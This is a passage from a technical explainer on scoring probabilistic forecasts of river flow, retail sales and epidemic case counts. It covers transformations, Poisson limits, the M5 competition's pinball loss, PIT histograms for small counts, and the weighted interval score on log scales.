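For example, suppose errors have a standard deviation of 0.02 mm per hour in the 95% of hours when flow is low and 0.4 mm per hour in the 5% when it is high. A constant-noise forecast uses the pooled standard deviation of 0.092 mm per hour, so its 90% intervals cover almost every low flow but only 29% of high flows. The reliability measure is 0.36 for low flows alone and 0.33 for all hours. Including the overconfident high-flow forecasts slightly improves the result because their calibration errors partly cancel those at low flow.

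Prieto and colleagues also evaluated the top 5% of flows separately. For these flows, the square-root transformation had slightly better median reliability, and untransformed flows had slightly better median precision and bias, but none of the differences was statistically significant. They conclude that users interested in floods can still use the transformations that work best overall.

The evidence for this is weak. The differences were small and varied a lot between catchments, and seven catchments are few for the Wilcoxon signed-rank test that Prieto and colleagues used. This test ranks the differences between two schemes by size and compares the ranks of the positive and negative ones. With seven pairs, a result is significant at the 5% level only if all the differences have the same sign, or if the single exception is one of the two smallest, so a real but moderate advantage could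 easily go undetected. It is also unclear whether the observed or the predicted flow had to exceed the threshold for the top 5%. If it was the observed flow, the selection favours forecasts that are too high, for the reason given in the simulated example.

### The referees' objections

Both anonymous referees on the preprint's public discussion page recommended publication after minor revisions. The first referee could not see in the flow charts that untransformed errors gave narrower intervals at high flows. *Reviews of paper "Simple Box-Cox probabilistic models for hourly streamflow predictions"* (2026) includes a reply clarifying that the comparison was with the other transformations and giving average interval widths for one month at Lasarte.

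| Flow at Lasarte | No transformation (mm per hour) | Log (mm per hour) |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 mm per hour | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| Above 1 mm per hour | 0.23 | 0.96 |
| Above 1.5 mm per hour | 0.24 | 0.44 |

The untransformed widths barely change, as expected. The log widths should keep rising with the predicted flow, so the drop from 0.96 to 0.44 is odd. One possible explanation is that the hours were grouped by observed flow and the model underpredicted the highest peak. The interval would then have been narrow when the river was highest, because a transformation can widen an interval only if the model predicts a high flow.

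The same referee asked why untransformed flows had the best median bias here but the worst in the 2017 comparison. The authors replied that the paragraph was wrong. The square root had the lowest bias in both comparisons, although in the hourly data the other three were not significantly worse.

The second referee asked how the offset A was chosen and whether the measures are comparable across time scales. In a second reply under the same title, the authors explained that A is 1% of the average flow, which gives 0.0013 mm per hour at Lasarte, and promised to test how much this choice matters. The test would be useful because the preprint gives this one value for the whole study. In the two semi-arid catchments, where only 8 or 9% of the rainfall reaches the river, 0.0013 mm per hour is probably much more than 1% of the average flow.

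The authors conceded that averaging results across hourly, daily and monthly time scales is "less obvious", but defended it because the measures have no units. This defence isn't convincing, because precision improves when hourly values are added up and some errors cancel. It improves even more if the forecasts wrongly treat lasting errors as temporary, so averaging across time scales can reward overconfident monthly forecasts.

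### Level-dependence that remains after the transformation

Even a good transformation can leave errors whose spread depends on the forecast level. In *Improving sub-seasonal streamflow forecasts across flow regimes*, McInerney, Thyer and colleagues (2021) examined forecasts made with λ = 0.2 and a first-order autoregressive model for 11 catchments in Australia's Murray-Darling basin. The forecasts looked reliable over all flows, but the day-ahead intervals were too narrow when the median forecast was in the top 5% and too wide when it was in the bottom half.

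The researchers then drew innovations for each forecast from past innovations whose predicted flows were within five percentile points of the forecast's own, rather than drawing them all from one distribution. Median day-ahead reliability improved from 0.32 to 0.17 for high flows and from 0.12 to 0.05 for low flows, while reliability over all flows hardly changed. Intervals became narrower at low flows and wider at high flows, and the CRPS improved for both groups.

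A likely reason is that errors persist less in wet weather, as Ammann and colleagues point out. If the correlation between successive daily errors is 0.95, the standard deviation of the innovations is 0.31 times that of the errors, and if the correlation is 0.8, it is 0.6 times. A transformation can therefore give the errors a constant spread while the innovations are still almost twice as large in floods.

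### Adding hours up to months

Reservoir managers often need the total flow over a month, and its uncertainty depends on how long errors last. If daily errors are independent, the 30-day total has a standard deviation only 5.5 times that of a single day, because positive and negative errors mostly cancel. If the correlation between successive days is 0.9, it is 20 times that of a single day. Ignoring this correlation would make the monthly interval less than a third of the correct width.

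Prieto and colleagues found that second- and third-order models captured the hour-to-hour persistence of errors better than a first-order one. With the log transformation and the third-order model, the reliability score, for which lower is better, barely changed from hourly to daily flows but rose from 0.083 to 0.216 for monthly flows. Normally distributed forecasts with about half the correct spread would give a similar score. The monthly improvement in precision, from 0.346 to 0.169, is therefore partly overconfidence. The first-order model's monthly forecasts were wider and more reliable, with a reliability score of 0.169, although it described the hourly errors less well.

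Prieto and colleagues suspect that the error model misses persistence over longer periods. Even a small lasting error would make such a model understate the uncertainty in monthly averages. Suppose 80% of the error variance comes from an error with an hour-to-hour correlation of 0.95, and 20% from an error that stays the same all month, perhaps because the hydrological model's groundwater estimate is wrong. A first-order model fitted to successive hours would have a correlation of 0.96. For a daily average, it would give a standard deviation of 0.86 times the hourly one, close to the correct value of 0.87. For a monthly average, it would give 0.26, when the correct value is 0.49.

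*Seamless streamflow forecasting at daily to monthly scales* (McInerney, Thyer and colleagues, 2022) added such slow errors to a daily model with λ = 0.2 by letting the average error vary with the season and the bias over the previous 30 days. In the same 11 Murray-Darling catchments, monthly totals of these daily forecasts were about as reliable and sharp as forecasts from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology's dedicated monthly model.

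## Retail sales: how much error is unavoidable at each sales rate

A shop's daily sales of one product are the sum of many customers' separate decisions. Probability theory therefore gives a good first estimate of how the spread of sales grows with the prediction, whereas hydrologists have to estimate this relationship for river flow from past errors. The theory also sets an approximate limit on how sharp a calibrated sales forecast can be.

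### From separate purchases to the Poisson distribution

Suppose N customers visit a supermarket in a day, and each independently buys one carton of oat milk with a small probability p. The number of cartons sold, s, has a binomial distribution:

P(s) = [N! / (s! (N − s)!)] pˢ (1 − p)^(N − s).

Let μ = Np be the expected sales. When N is large and p is small, N!/(N − s)! is close to Nˢ and (1 − p)^(N − s) is close to e^(−μ). What remains is the Poisson distribution:

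P(s) = e^(−μ) μˢ / s!.

If each of 500 customers has a 1% chance of buying a carton, the chance of selling exactly three cartons is 14.02% under the binomial formula and 14.04% under the Poisson formula. When the purchase probability p is small, the binomial variance, Np(1 − p), is close to the mean, Np, and in the Poisson distribution the variance equals the mean. Even a forecaster who knew the sales rate μ exactly would therefore face errors with a standard deviation of √μ.

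| Sales rate (items a day) | Standard deviation | Mean absolute error | As a share of sales | Expected CRPS | As a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.10 | 100% | 0.09 | 91% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.74 | 74% | 0.52 | 52% |
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 25% | 1.8 | 18% |
| 100 | 10 | 8.0 | 8% | 5.6 | 6% |

These are the best achievable averages at each sales rate. The absolute errors are distances from the median. For the slowest-selling product the median is zero, so every item sold counts as an error.

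Predicting each loyalty-card customer separately usually makes a grocery sales forecast only slightly sharper than a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals the expected sales μ. If customer i independently buys with probability pᵢ, the variance is μ minus the sum of the pᵢ². With 100 regular customers who each have a 5% chance of buying, expected sales are 5 and the variance falls only from 5 to 4.75. With ten customers who each have a 50% chance, it would fall to 2.5, but few grocery products have such predictable buyers. Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, therefore treat the Poisson distribution as the approximate limit on sharpness in grocery retail.

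### Why slow sellers look badly forecast

Tichy and colleagues demonstrate the problem on Walmart sales data from the M5, a 2020 forecasting competition. They estimated which mixture of sales rates would produce the observed sales, then assigned each observed sales figure a rate that could have produced it. Nobody could have issued these "forecasts" in advance, because they use the outcomes. But the sales at each predicted rate follow a Poisson distribution, so the forecasts are equally good in every department.

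| Department | Average daily sales per product and store | Mean absolute error | As a share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foods 3 | 2.45 | 0.90 | 37% |
| Household 1 | 1.49 | 0.74 | 50% |
| Hobbies 2 | 0.32 | 0.24 | 77% |

Random variation in sales causes forecast errors that grow with the square root of the sales rate. Absolute errors are therefore larger in the food department, where sales rates are higher, while relative errors are larger in the hobby department, where they are lower. A manager who used either measure to choose which department's forecasts to improve would be reacting to random noise.

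Fixed thresholds for relative error can also cause false alarms when sales slow. If a product's sales fall from three a day to one, the relative error of a perfect forecast rises from 45% to 74%, which would set off an alarm at 70%.

### Unknown rates, multiple purchases and empty shelves

Forecasters never know the sales rate exactly. If the true rate varies around the forecast μ with variance v, the variance of sales becomes μ + v. If the rate follows a gamma distribution, sales follow a negative binomial distribution. Uncertainty about the rate matters mainly for fast sellers. Suppose the rate has a standard deviation of 20% of its mean. At one item a day, the variance of sales is 1.04, barely more than the 1 it would be if the rate were known. At 100 a day, it is 500 instead of 100, so the standard deviation more than doubles.

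Customers who buy several items at once also add variance. At the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, customers buy 87.5% of items singly, 9.8% in pairs and 1.5% in threes, according to Tichy and colleagues. If the number of purchases follows a Poisson distribution, the ratio of variance to mean equals the average size of the purchase to which an item belongs. Here the ratio is at least 1.16, so the standard deviation is about 8% above the Poisson value. The effect is far larger for bathroom tiles, which customers usually buy by the dozen.

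Limited stock lowers the unavoidable error because sales cannot exceed what is on the shelf. Suppose demand is Poisson with a mean of 5 and the shop starts each day with eight items. Sales then average 4.88 with a variance of 3.95. A forecast of 5, the mean demand, would have a mean absolute error of 1.63, compared with 1.75 for a perfect forecast with unlimited stock.

### Grading the forecasts at each sales rate

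To find out where forecasts really need work, Tichy and colleagues compare each one with what is achievable at its own level.

1. They group cases by predicted sales, since grouping by actual sales would recreate the forecaster's dilemma. The groups are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, typically with five between 1 and 10 and five between 10 and 100.
2. For each group, they calculate the expected score if sales were Poisson at the predicted rates. This is the "perfect" value.
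3. They calculate the same score for sales that vary more than that, using negative binomial distributions. At a prediction of 10, a variance of 18 defines "excellent", 26 "good", 37 "OK", 48 "fair", 73 "insufficient" and 136 "unacceptable".
4. They extend these grades to other predictions with the variance function μ + fμ^γ, where f sets the grade and γ = 1.5.
5. They place the group's actual score on a scale from 0% (unacceptable) to 100% (perfect), and average over groups, weighted by the number of cases. Bias, the ratio of total predicted to total actual sales, gets a separate grade in the same way.

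The exponent γ matters a great deal away from 10. The table gives the variance that counts as "good" under three choices.

| γ | Prediction of 1 | Prediction of 10 | Prediction of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 | 26 | 260 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 26 | 606 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 26 | 1,700 |

An exponent of 1 would be right if the extra noise came from many independent sources, and 2 if one shared error moved all sales up or down together. Tichy and colleagues argue that retail lies in between, because an unexpectedly busy day affects every product while other surprises affect only one. Adding the two kinds of noise gives a linear term plus a quadratic one, so the single exponent of 1.5 is an empirical compromise, though the scores of real forecasts followed its curves closely over several orders of magnitude.

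### Results on the M5 data and at Sainsbury's

The method gave these ratings to five forecasts of the M5 data. The noise rating uses the CRPS divided by average sales.

| Forecast | Noise rating | Bias rating | Total predicted ÷ total actual sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial perfect forecast | 99.9% | 98.2% | 0.99 |
| LightGBM (a machine-learning model built from decision trees) | 66.4% | 87.6% | 0.99 |
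| Average for the same weekday over the last 28 days | 57.4% | 53.1% | 0.96 |
| Yesterday's sales | 41.0% | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| The same number for every product | 16.4% | 71.3% | 0.96 |

Using yesterday's sales as the forecast gives almost no bias overall but the worst bias rating. After a day without sales the forecast is zero, which is too low, and after an unusually good day it is too high. These errors cancel in the total but not within the groups.

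The last row shows how to detect a lack of sharpness with the Poisson benchmark. A forecast of 1.39 items for every product is nearly right on average, but it groups products with very different true rates. The variance of sales in that group is the Poisson variance plus the variance of the true rates, so the excess over the Poisson variance measures the differences in rate that the forecaster missed.

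LightGBM's relative error was higher in Household 1 (66%) than in Foods 3 (57%), but its household forecasts were closer to the unavoidable error, with a noise rating of 76% against 65%. Hobbies 2 had a noise rating of 64%, but its main problem was bias, since its forecasts added up to only 86% of sales.

The revised paper also rates Blue Yonder's forecasting product, Demand Edge, on more than 250 million next-day forecasts for Sainsbury's from October 2023. The overall noise rating was 84.7% and the overall bias rating was 78.7%. Relative error was 37% for fresh food, 58% for ambient (unrefrigerated) goods and 75% for non-food items. The noise ratings for these categories were much closer together, at 89%, 80% and 79%, so most of the difference in relative error came from the sales rates.

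All the authors work for Blue Yonder, which sells these forecasts and has filed patent applications on the rating method. The company benefits if customers accept that most of the remaining error is unavoidable, and the authors advise refusing requests for substantial improvement when a forecast is close to the Poisson limit. Anyone can repeat the M5 analysis, but the Sainsbury's data are private. The authors also chose the grade boundaries, so a grade of "excellent" has no independent meaning. They set the boundaries so that the single-number forecast for the M5 would be rated "insufficient" on most measures.

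Demand Edge and LightGBM cannot be compared fairly across the two datasets either, because the M5 forecasts were made up to 28 days ahead and the Sainsbury's forecasts only one. The Sainsbury's analysis also left out cases with no sales despite a prediction of 20 or more, assuming that the shelf was empty. That is usually sensible, since the Poisson probability of no sales when 20 are expected is about two in a billion. But the rule would also remove any of these cases in which the shelf was stocked and the model's prediction was badly wrong.

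### When the Poisson limit is the wrong benchmark

Blue Yonder's *Calibration and Sharpness* concedes that the assumptions often fail and calls the Poisson distribution "an approximate, albeit sometimes unreachable, ideal case".

Good forecasts look bad if no forecast can reach the limit. Suppose a customer buys 40 tiles from a hardware shop about every four days, so the shop sells ten a day on average. The variance of daily sales is 400, so the method would grade a perfect forecast "unacceptable". An analyst who knows the sizes of past purchases can calculate a fairer benchmark. Tichy and colleagues attribute most of the gap at Sainsbury's to purchases of several items, but did not quantify this.

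The limit is also unrealistically low for large totals. In the period that Tichy and colleagues examined, the M5 products together sold about 44,000 items a day. The Poisson standard deviation for that total is only 210 items, or 0.5%. Holidays, weather and paydays shift the sales of many products at once, so no forecaster could expect errors that small.

Forecasts may beat the limit because the benchmark is too lenient, stock ran out, the group contains too few cases, or the analyst tested the model on the data used to fit it. Bias can also move a forecast into a group with an easier benchmark. Tichy and colleagues therefore recommend treating such results with suspicion. They also recommend averaging the group ratings, because in a pooled score, groups that seem better than perfect can offset poor ones.

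Even where the Poisson assumptions are reasonable, a gap alone doesn't show whether a better forecast could close it. The variance can exceed the mean because the forecaster ignored an advertised discount, which was avoidable, or because a local school bought 30 cartons without warning.

### How the M5 competition scored intervals

Entrants in the M5 uncertainty competition had to forecast nine quantiles of daily sales over 28 days. These were the 0.5%, 2.5%, 16.5%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 83.5%, 97.5% and 99.5% quantiles, which give the median and four central intervals (Makridakis, Spiliotis and colleagues, 2021, *The M5 uncertainty competition*). The competition covered 42,840 series, from sales of single products in single shops to total sales across all shops.

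The score for each quantile was the pinball loss. For a forecast q of the quantile with probability u,

loss = u(y − q) if y ≥ q, and (1 − u)(q − y) if y < q.

For the 97.5% quantile, each item sold above the forecast adds 0.975 to the loss, and each item by which sales fall short of the forecast adds 0.025. The losses at the two ends of a central interval add up to α/2 times the interval score. To compare products, the organisers divided each product's loss by its average absolute day-to-day change in sales, measured on past data from its first sale onwards. *Scalable Probabilistic Forecasting in Retail with Gradient Boosted Trees* (2023) gives the full formula.

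This scaling works well for products with steady demand. If daily sales are independent draws from one distribution, the average change between days is E|X − X′|, and the expected CRPS of a perfect forecast is half of that at any sales rate. The nine quantiles only approximate the CRPS, but a perfect Poisson forecast still scores between 0.16 and 0.18 at rates of 0.1, 1 and 100 items a day. Epidemic forecasters have the same aim when they score logarithms or square roots of counts. The scaling fails when demand changes. If a product used to sell one item a day and now sells four, even a perfect forecast scores about 0.35, because the organisers divide its errors by the smaller daily changes from when sales were lower.

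Lokad, a supply-chain software company that entered a team, points out that the contest weighted all twelve levels of aggregation equally. The 30,490 series for single products in single shops made up 71% of all series but only about 8% of the score, so a team could do well overall with mediocre forecasts of the small counts that matter for restocking shelves.

### What the M5 revealed about the intervals

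*M5 Competition Uncertainty* (Ziel, 2021) shows that the variance of sales exceeds the mean in almost every product series. Part of this excess is predictable. A product that sells an average of one a day on weekdays and four a day at weekends has a variance about twice its mean over the whole week, even if its sales are Poisson every day. For prediction intervals, the variance should therefore be compared with the mean after the forecast has accounted for such patterns.

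Ziel fitted models in which both the mean and the spread depend on recent sales, the weekday, the product and the shop. The average pinball loss was 0.2112 with a Poisson distribution and 0.2105 with a negative binomial, a difference of 0.3%. The competition's best benchmark, the time-series model ARIMA, scored 0.2299. Choosing the best of seven distributions for each cluster of similar products lowered the loss to 0.2058. Most of the improvement over ARIMA was at the 50% and 75% quantiles rather than in the tails.

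The pinball loss, like the CRPS, reacts weakly to errors in spread, so the small gap between Poisson and negative binomial doesn't mean that their tails are equally good. The difference was clearer on a criterion based on the log score, where Poisson scored 2.27 and the negative binomial 2.10 (lower is better).

The choice of score also affected the competitors' ranking. *Asymmetric Penalties Underlie Proper Loss Functions in Probabilistic Forecasting* (2025) rescored the 50 best entries and found that the log score favoured forecasters who stated larger variances, while the CRPS favoured those who stated smaller ones. The competition's own score is closely related to the CRPS and may also favour smaller variances. The log scores are less certain because calculating them required converting nine quantiles into a full density.

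*A white-boxed ISSM approach to estimate uncertainty distributions of Walmart sales* (de Rezende, Egert and colleagues, 2021) describes a fairly simple model that ranked first for single products in single shops and sixth overall among 909 entries. The model gives each product a negative binomial distribution whose variance is a fixed multiple of its mean. The mean follows recent sales and known patterns such as weekdays and holidays. The team simulated 10,000 possible sales histories per product and read off the quantiles. The variance is linear in the mean within each product, but the multiple differs between products, so the result does not contradict the exponent of 1.5 for a whole assortment.

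Stephan Kolassa of the software company SAP criticised the official benchmarks because they assume normal errors with constant variance, which can produce forecasts of fractional or even negative sales. In *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition* (2021), he tested alternatives designed for counts. The table gives their scaled pinball losses.

| Benchmark | Single products in single shops | All sales combined |
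|---|---|---|
| Past sales on the same weekday | 0.310 | 0.507 |
| All past sales | 0.312 | 0.501 |
| Zero-inflated Poisson (adds extra probability of no sales) | 0.327 | 1.074 |
| Poisson | 0.360 | 1.074 |

At the product level, these benchmarks were competitive with the top 50 entries. To Kolassa's surprise, ARIMA still appeared to beat them, although its error distribution is wrong for counts. Unlike the simple benchmarks, ARIMA follows changes in demand, so getting the level right may matter more than choosing the right count distribution. For the combined sales, the Poisson intervals were much too narrow, as expected with a standard deviation of 0.5%.

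Better intervals do not always change what a shop orders, because many products cannot be ordered singly. Kolassa reports that a European retailer could order only 168 of 929 products singly, while 381 came in cartons of 12. Forecasts of 5 and 7 items for the 97.5% quantile would often lead to the same order of one carton.

### PIT histograms for small counts

With small counts, the ordinary PIT fails even for perfect forecasts. A Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.4 gives a 67% chance of no sales, so the PIT is exactly 0.67 on about two days in three and is never lower. The randomised PIT, the random draw described in the first section, solves this by taking a value between F(s − 1) and F(s), the cumulative probabilities just below and at the observed count s. A day without sales gives a value between 0 and 0.67, and a day with one sale gives one between 0.67 and 0.94.

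The random draws make the histogram slightly different each time. Czado, Gneiting and Held proposed a version in 2009 that avoids this by spreading each observation evenly over its interval. In a histogram with ten bars, a day without sales adds 0.149 to each of the first six bars and 0.105 to the seventh. Formally, each observation contributes the function

(u − F(s − 1)) / (F(s) − F(s − 1)),

set to 0 below its interval and to 1 above it. The analyst averages these functions over all cases, and the height of each bar is the increase in the average from one edge of the bar to the other, as *Latent Gaussian Count Time Series* (2018) describes.

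*Assessing predictive count data distributions* (Kolassa, 2016) gives an example in which the histogram is needed. It compares a Poisson and a negative binomial distribution that both have a mean of 0.4 and a median of 0, and so lead to identical point forecasts. But the chance of selling more than three items is 0.08% under the Poisson and 2.6% under the negative binomial, 34 times as high. If a forecaster predicts the Poisson but sales follow the negative binomial, the first six bars of the histogram each contain 12% of cases, the eighth and ninth 4% each, and the last 11%, because there are more days with no sales and more with several than expected under the Poisson.

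Kolassa applied the randomised PIT to daily sales of 1,000 products at each of two European retailers. Poisson regression clearly failed. Negative binomial regression did about as well as using past sales on the same weekday. Every method understated the probability of high sales.

For very slow sellers, some of the histogram's ten bars are redundant. When every forecast is Poisson with a mean of 0.4, the first six bars always have the same height because they all come from days without sales. Errors are visible only in the shares of days with zero, one, two or more sales, so detecting a bad upper tail takes a lot of data. Analysts can also plot these shares directly. For the artificial perfect forecast, Tichy and colleagues compared actual and Poisson frequencies separately for predictions near 2, 5 and 10. A rootogram makes the same comparison on a square-root scale, where random variation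 in the frequencies is about equally large for common and rare counts.

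## Epidemic case counts: scores that grow with the size of the forecast

Infections are counts, like sales, but each infection can cause others, so an outbreak can grow tenfold within weeks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, forecasters predicted weekly counts ranging from fewer than ten to more than 100,000. Averaging the scores of these forecasts requires deciding how much weight to give errors in small outbreaks relative to errors in large ones, and researchers disagree about this.

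### Quantile forecasts and the weighted interval score

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, and later a European one, collected forecasts from many independent teams every week in a common format. For each place and each week ahead, a team stated 23 quantiles of the predictive distribution: 1%, 2.5%, every fifth percentage point from 5% to 95%, 97.5% and 99%. These give the median and 11 central intervals, with stated probabilities from 10% to 98%. *Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (Bracher, Ray and colleagues, 2021) explains that earlier influenza competitions had asked for the probabilities of fixed bins, but nobody could quickly define sensible bins for a new disease whose counts differed so much between places. The US hub still uses 23 quantiles, now for hospital admissions in 52 states and territories, according to *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical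 software* (2026).

The hubs score these forecasts with the weighted interval score (WIS), which combines the interval scores of all the intervals with the absolute error of the median m. With K intervals, where interval k has stated probability 1 − αₖ and interval score ISₖ,

WIS = [½ |y − m| + Σ (αₖ/2) ISₖ] / (K + ½).

The interval score multiplies the distance of a miss by 2/αₖ, and the weight αₖ/2 cancels this factor. Each interval therefore contributes the distance by which the outcome missed it, plus αₖ/2 times its width. The WIS is twice the average pinball loss over the quantiles, so it is similar to the M5 score but unscaled. It has the same units as the counts. With many evenly spaced intervals, it approximates the CRPS.

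The score splits into three parts. Dispersion is the weighted sum of the interval widths. Overprediction consists of the penalties for outcomes below the median and the intervals, and underprediction consists of the penalties for outcomes above them. Suppose a team forecasts a median of 100 cases, a 50% interval from 80 to 130 and a 90% interval from 50 to 200. The divisor is 2.5, and the dispersion is (0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 150)/2.5 = 8, regardless of the outcome.

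| Observed cases | Dispersion | Overprediction | Underprediction | WIS | Absolute error of the median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 8 | 32 | 0 | 40 | 60 |
| 110 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 10 |
| 230 | 8 | 0 | 78 | 86 | 130 |

For 230 cases, the underprediction is half the median's error (65) plus the distances by which the count lies above the two intervals (100 and 30), all divided by 2.5. A team with a high average WIS can see from the split whether its intervals were too wide or its forecasts too high or too low.

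### Even perfect forecasts score worse at high counts

The expected CRPS of a perfect normal forecast is σ/√π, as the simulated example showed, so it grows whenever the standard deviation does. For epidemic counts, a negative binomial distribution with variance μ + μ²/10 is a plausible model. At a mean of 10 the standard deviation is 4.5, and the normal approximation gives an expected CRPS of 2.5. At a mean of 1,000 the standard deviation is 318 and the expected CRPS is 179. (The exact value is about 177.)

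If a forecaster covers one country at each of these levels, the larger one accounts for almost 99% of the total score. A rival who scores 2% worse there falls 3.6 points behind and could not recover them in the smaller country even with a perfect score of zero.

Influenza forecasts in the United States show the same imbalance. *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* (Frutos, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reports the average WIS of the ensemble forecast that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used in its FluSight programme. This ensemble is the median of the teams' forecasts of weekly hospital admissions. The peaks in the last column come from *Data-driven forecasting of Flu, RSV, and COVID-19 related outcomes* (2026).

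| Season | Ensemble WIS, national | Ensemble WIS, states and territories | Baseline WIS, national | Peak weekly admissions, national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 2,590 | 62 | 3,716 | under 30,000 |
| 2023–24 | 1,804 | 43 | 2,454 | under 25,000 |
| 2024–25 | 2,828 | 75 | 5,025 | over 50,000 |

The national score is about 40 times the average state's. If an evaluator pooled the nation with the 52 states and territories, the national score would make up more than 40% of the total. The ratio also indicates that states' errors tend to go in the same direction. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel in the national sum, and the ratio would be nearer ten.

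Comparing raw WIS between seasons is just as misleading. The national ensemble had its worst raw WIS in 2024–25, the season with by far the highest peak. The baseline, which carries the last observed value forward, also did much worse that season. Relative to the baseline, the ensemble improved, with a WIS 44% below the baseline's in 2024–25, compared with 26% below it the year before.

### How a transformation evens out the scores

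Bosse, Abbott and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring epidemiological forecasts on transformed scales*, propose applying a function g, such as the logarithm, to both the forecasts and the observations before computing the score. Hydrologists transform flows to build their forecasts, but here only the evaluator needs to apply the transformation, and teams can build their forecasts however they like.

As with river flow, the transformation multiplies small errors by its slope, so a perfect forecaster's expected CRPS on the new scale is

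E CRPS ≈ g′(μ) σ / √π.

This is the same at every level if the slope of g is proportional to 1/σ, which gives two simple cases:

- If the standard deviation is proportional to the mean, σ² = cμ², the slope should be proportional to 1/μ. That is the logarithm, and the expected score is √(c/π).
- If the variance is proportional to the mean, σ² = cμ, the slope should be proportional to 1/√μ. That is the square root, whose slope is 1/(2√μ), and the expected score is ½√(c/π).

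The table applies the approximation to the negative binomial distribution above and to the Poisson distribution, the benchmark for retail sales.

| Mean | Negative binomial: no transformation, square root, log | Poisson: no transformation, square root, log |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5, 0.40, 0.25 | 1.8, 0.28, 0.18 |
| 100 | 18.7, 0.94, 0.19 | 5.6, 0.28, 0.056 |
| 1,000 | 179, 2.8, 0.18 | 17.8, 0.28, 0.018 |
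| 10,000 | 1,785, 8.9, 0.18 | 56, 0.28, 0.0056 |

The logarithm roughly stabilizes the variance of negative binomial counts once the mean is large enough for the quadratic term to dominate the variance. For Poisson counts it overcorrects, and the smallest targets dominate the average score. The evaluator therefore has to know roughly how the spread of the errors grows before choosing a transformation. The approximation is rough when a distribution is wide relative to its mean, because the slope of g changes a lot across the distribution.

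### Why the transformed score is still proper

A forecast distribution for the number of cases implies one for the logarithm of that number, and if the first is the true distribution, so is the second. The CRPS therefore still rewards honest forecasts when it is applied to log cases instead of cases. Quantiles can be converted one by one, because the 90% quantile of log cases is the logarithm of the 90% quantile of cases. Coverage also stays the same, as in the conversion from wind speed to power. *Performance evaluation of RespiCast ensemble forecasts for primary care syndromic indicators* (2025) found that a European ensemble's intervals for respiratory illness tended to be too narrow, which a change of scale would not correct.

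The transformation must be strictly increasing, because otherwise different forecasts could become identical and the score would no longer be strictly proper. It must also not depend on the forecast or on anything unknown when the team made the forecast. Dividing by population or by last week's count is allowed, but dividing by the count that later occurs is generally not, because it weights each forecast's score by the outcome, as in the forecaster's dilemma.

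Bosse and colleagues suspected that dividing by the forecaster's own predicted mean would also make the score improper, but knew of no theoretical argument. One argument is that the expected CRPS is lowest when the forecast is honest, so raising the stated mean very slightly leaves it practically unchanged. The divisor still grows, so the ratio falls and the forecaster gains by exaggerating.

Taking the logarithm of the scores, instead of scoring the logarithms of the forecasts and outcomes, gives an improper rule. In a simulation by Bosse and colleagues, the logarithm of the outcome had a standard deviation of 1, yet the forecaster achieved the best expected log CRPS by stating a standard deviation of 0.9. Taking the logarithm of the score shrinks the penalty for very bad forecasts, so the rule penalizes overconfidence too little.

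### Relative error and growth rate

On the log scale, the absolute error of a point forecast ŷ for an outcome y is |ln ŷ − ln y|, which depends only on the ratio of forecast to outcome. A forecast of 120 cases when 100 occur has a log error of 0.18, close to its percentage error of 20%. For larger misses, the log error is closer to the symmetric percentage error, which divides by the average of forecast and outcome, than to the ordinary percentage error. If the forecast is 200 and the outcome 100, the log error is 0.69, the symmetric error 67% and the ordinary error 100%. The log-scale CRPS extends the absolute log error to forecast distributions.

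The second reading comes from the way epidemics grow. If cases start at y₀ and grow at an average rate r, they reach y₀e^(rt) after time t. For a forecaster who predicts the rate r̂ from the same starting point,

|ln ŷ − ln y| = t |r̂ − r|,

so the log score measures the error in the growth rate, multiplied by the length of the forecast. Suppose there are 1,000 cases now and the true rate is 0.3 a week, which gives 1,822 cases in two weeks. A forecaster who expects a rate of 0.1 predicts 1,221, and one who expects 0.5 predicts 2,718. Both have a log error of 0.4. In cases, however, the first is off by 601 and the second by 896. Without the transformation, underestimating the growth rate is a third cheaper than overestimating it by the same amount, and the discount grows with the length of the forecast.

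### The European hub on two scales

Bosse and colleagues tested the effect on forecasts submitted to the European hub between March 2021 and December 2022. They used forecasts of reported cases and deaths one to four weeks ahead in 32 locations, from the seven models that had regularly forecast all of these. They removed about 13% of the observations, mostly because the hub had marked them as anomalies. They also removed a few wildly wrong forecasts (under 0.2% per model), which they say a normal evaluation should keep. They used ln(x + 1) because some counts were zero.

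They regressed the logarithm of the ensemble's WIS on the logarithm of its median forecast. This resembles the Park regression, except that a slope of 1 means the standard deviation is proportional to the level, and a slope of 0.5 means the variance is. Using the forecast instead of the outcome avoids the forecaster's dilemma. The slopes were between 0.84 and 0.88 for cases and between 0.83 and 0.89 for deaths, so the scores grew a little more slowly than the forecasts.

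For case forecasts two weeks ahead, the slope of 0.88 implies that the WIS is more than 3,000 times as large at a median of 100,000 as at a median of 10. After a square-root transformation, the scores at these two levels still differed by more than a factor of ten. After the log transformation, they differed by a factor of about two, with the higher scores at the low counts. The log transformation therefore suits these data better, though it overcorrects slightly. The regression describes one imperfect ensemble, so its slopes reflect both unavoidable noise and the ensemble's errors at each level.

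The log transformation changed which errors were penalised most. In Germany, scores on the original scale heavily penalised the hub's ensemble for predicting further growth in May 2022, when cases were already falling. Scores on the log scale penalised it more for missing the start of an upswing from low counts, as in July 2021. In an invented example, predicting 120,000 cases when 80,000 occur is an error of 40,000 cases, or 0.41 on the log scale. Predicting 1,000 when 2,000 occur is an error of only 1,000 cases, but 0.69 on the log scale.

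For a single target, the models mostly kept their order. Their order on average scores changed considerably, and the two scales agreed less at longer horizons. The hub's ensemble ranked first on both. Among the case forecasts, the largest changes affected two models:

- A model called ILM-EKF improved, because it often overshot and the log scale penalises large overshoots less.
- The hub's baseline fell back. It often gave some probability to zero cases, and an interval that reaches zero is extremely wide on a log scale.

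### What to add before taking logarithms

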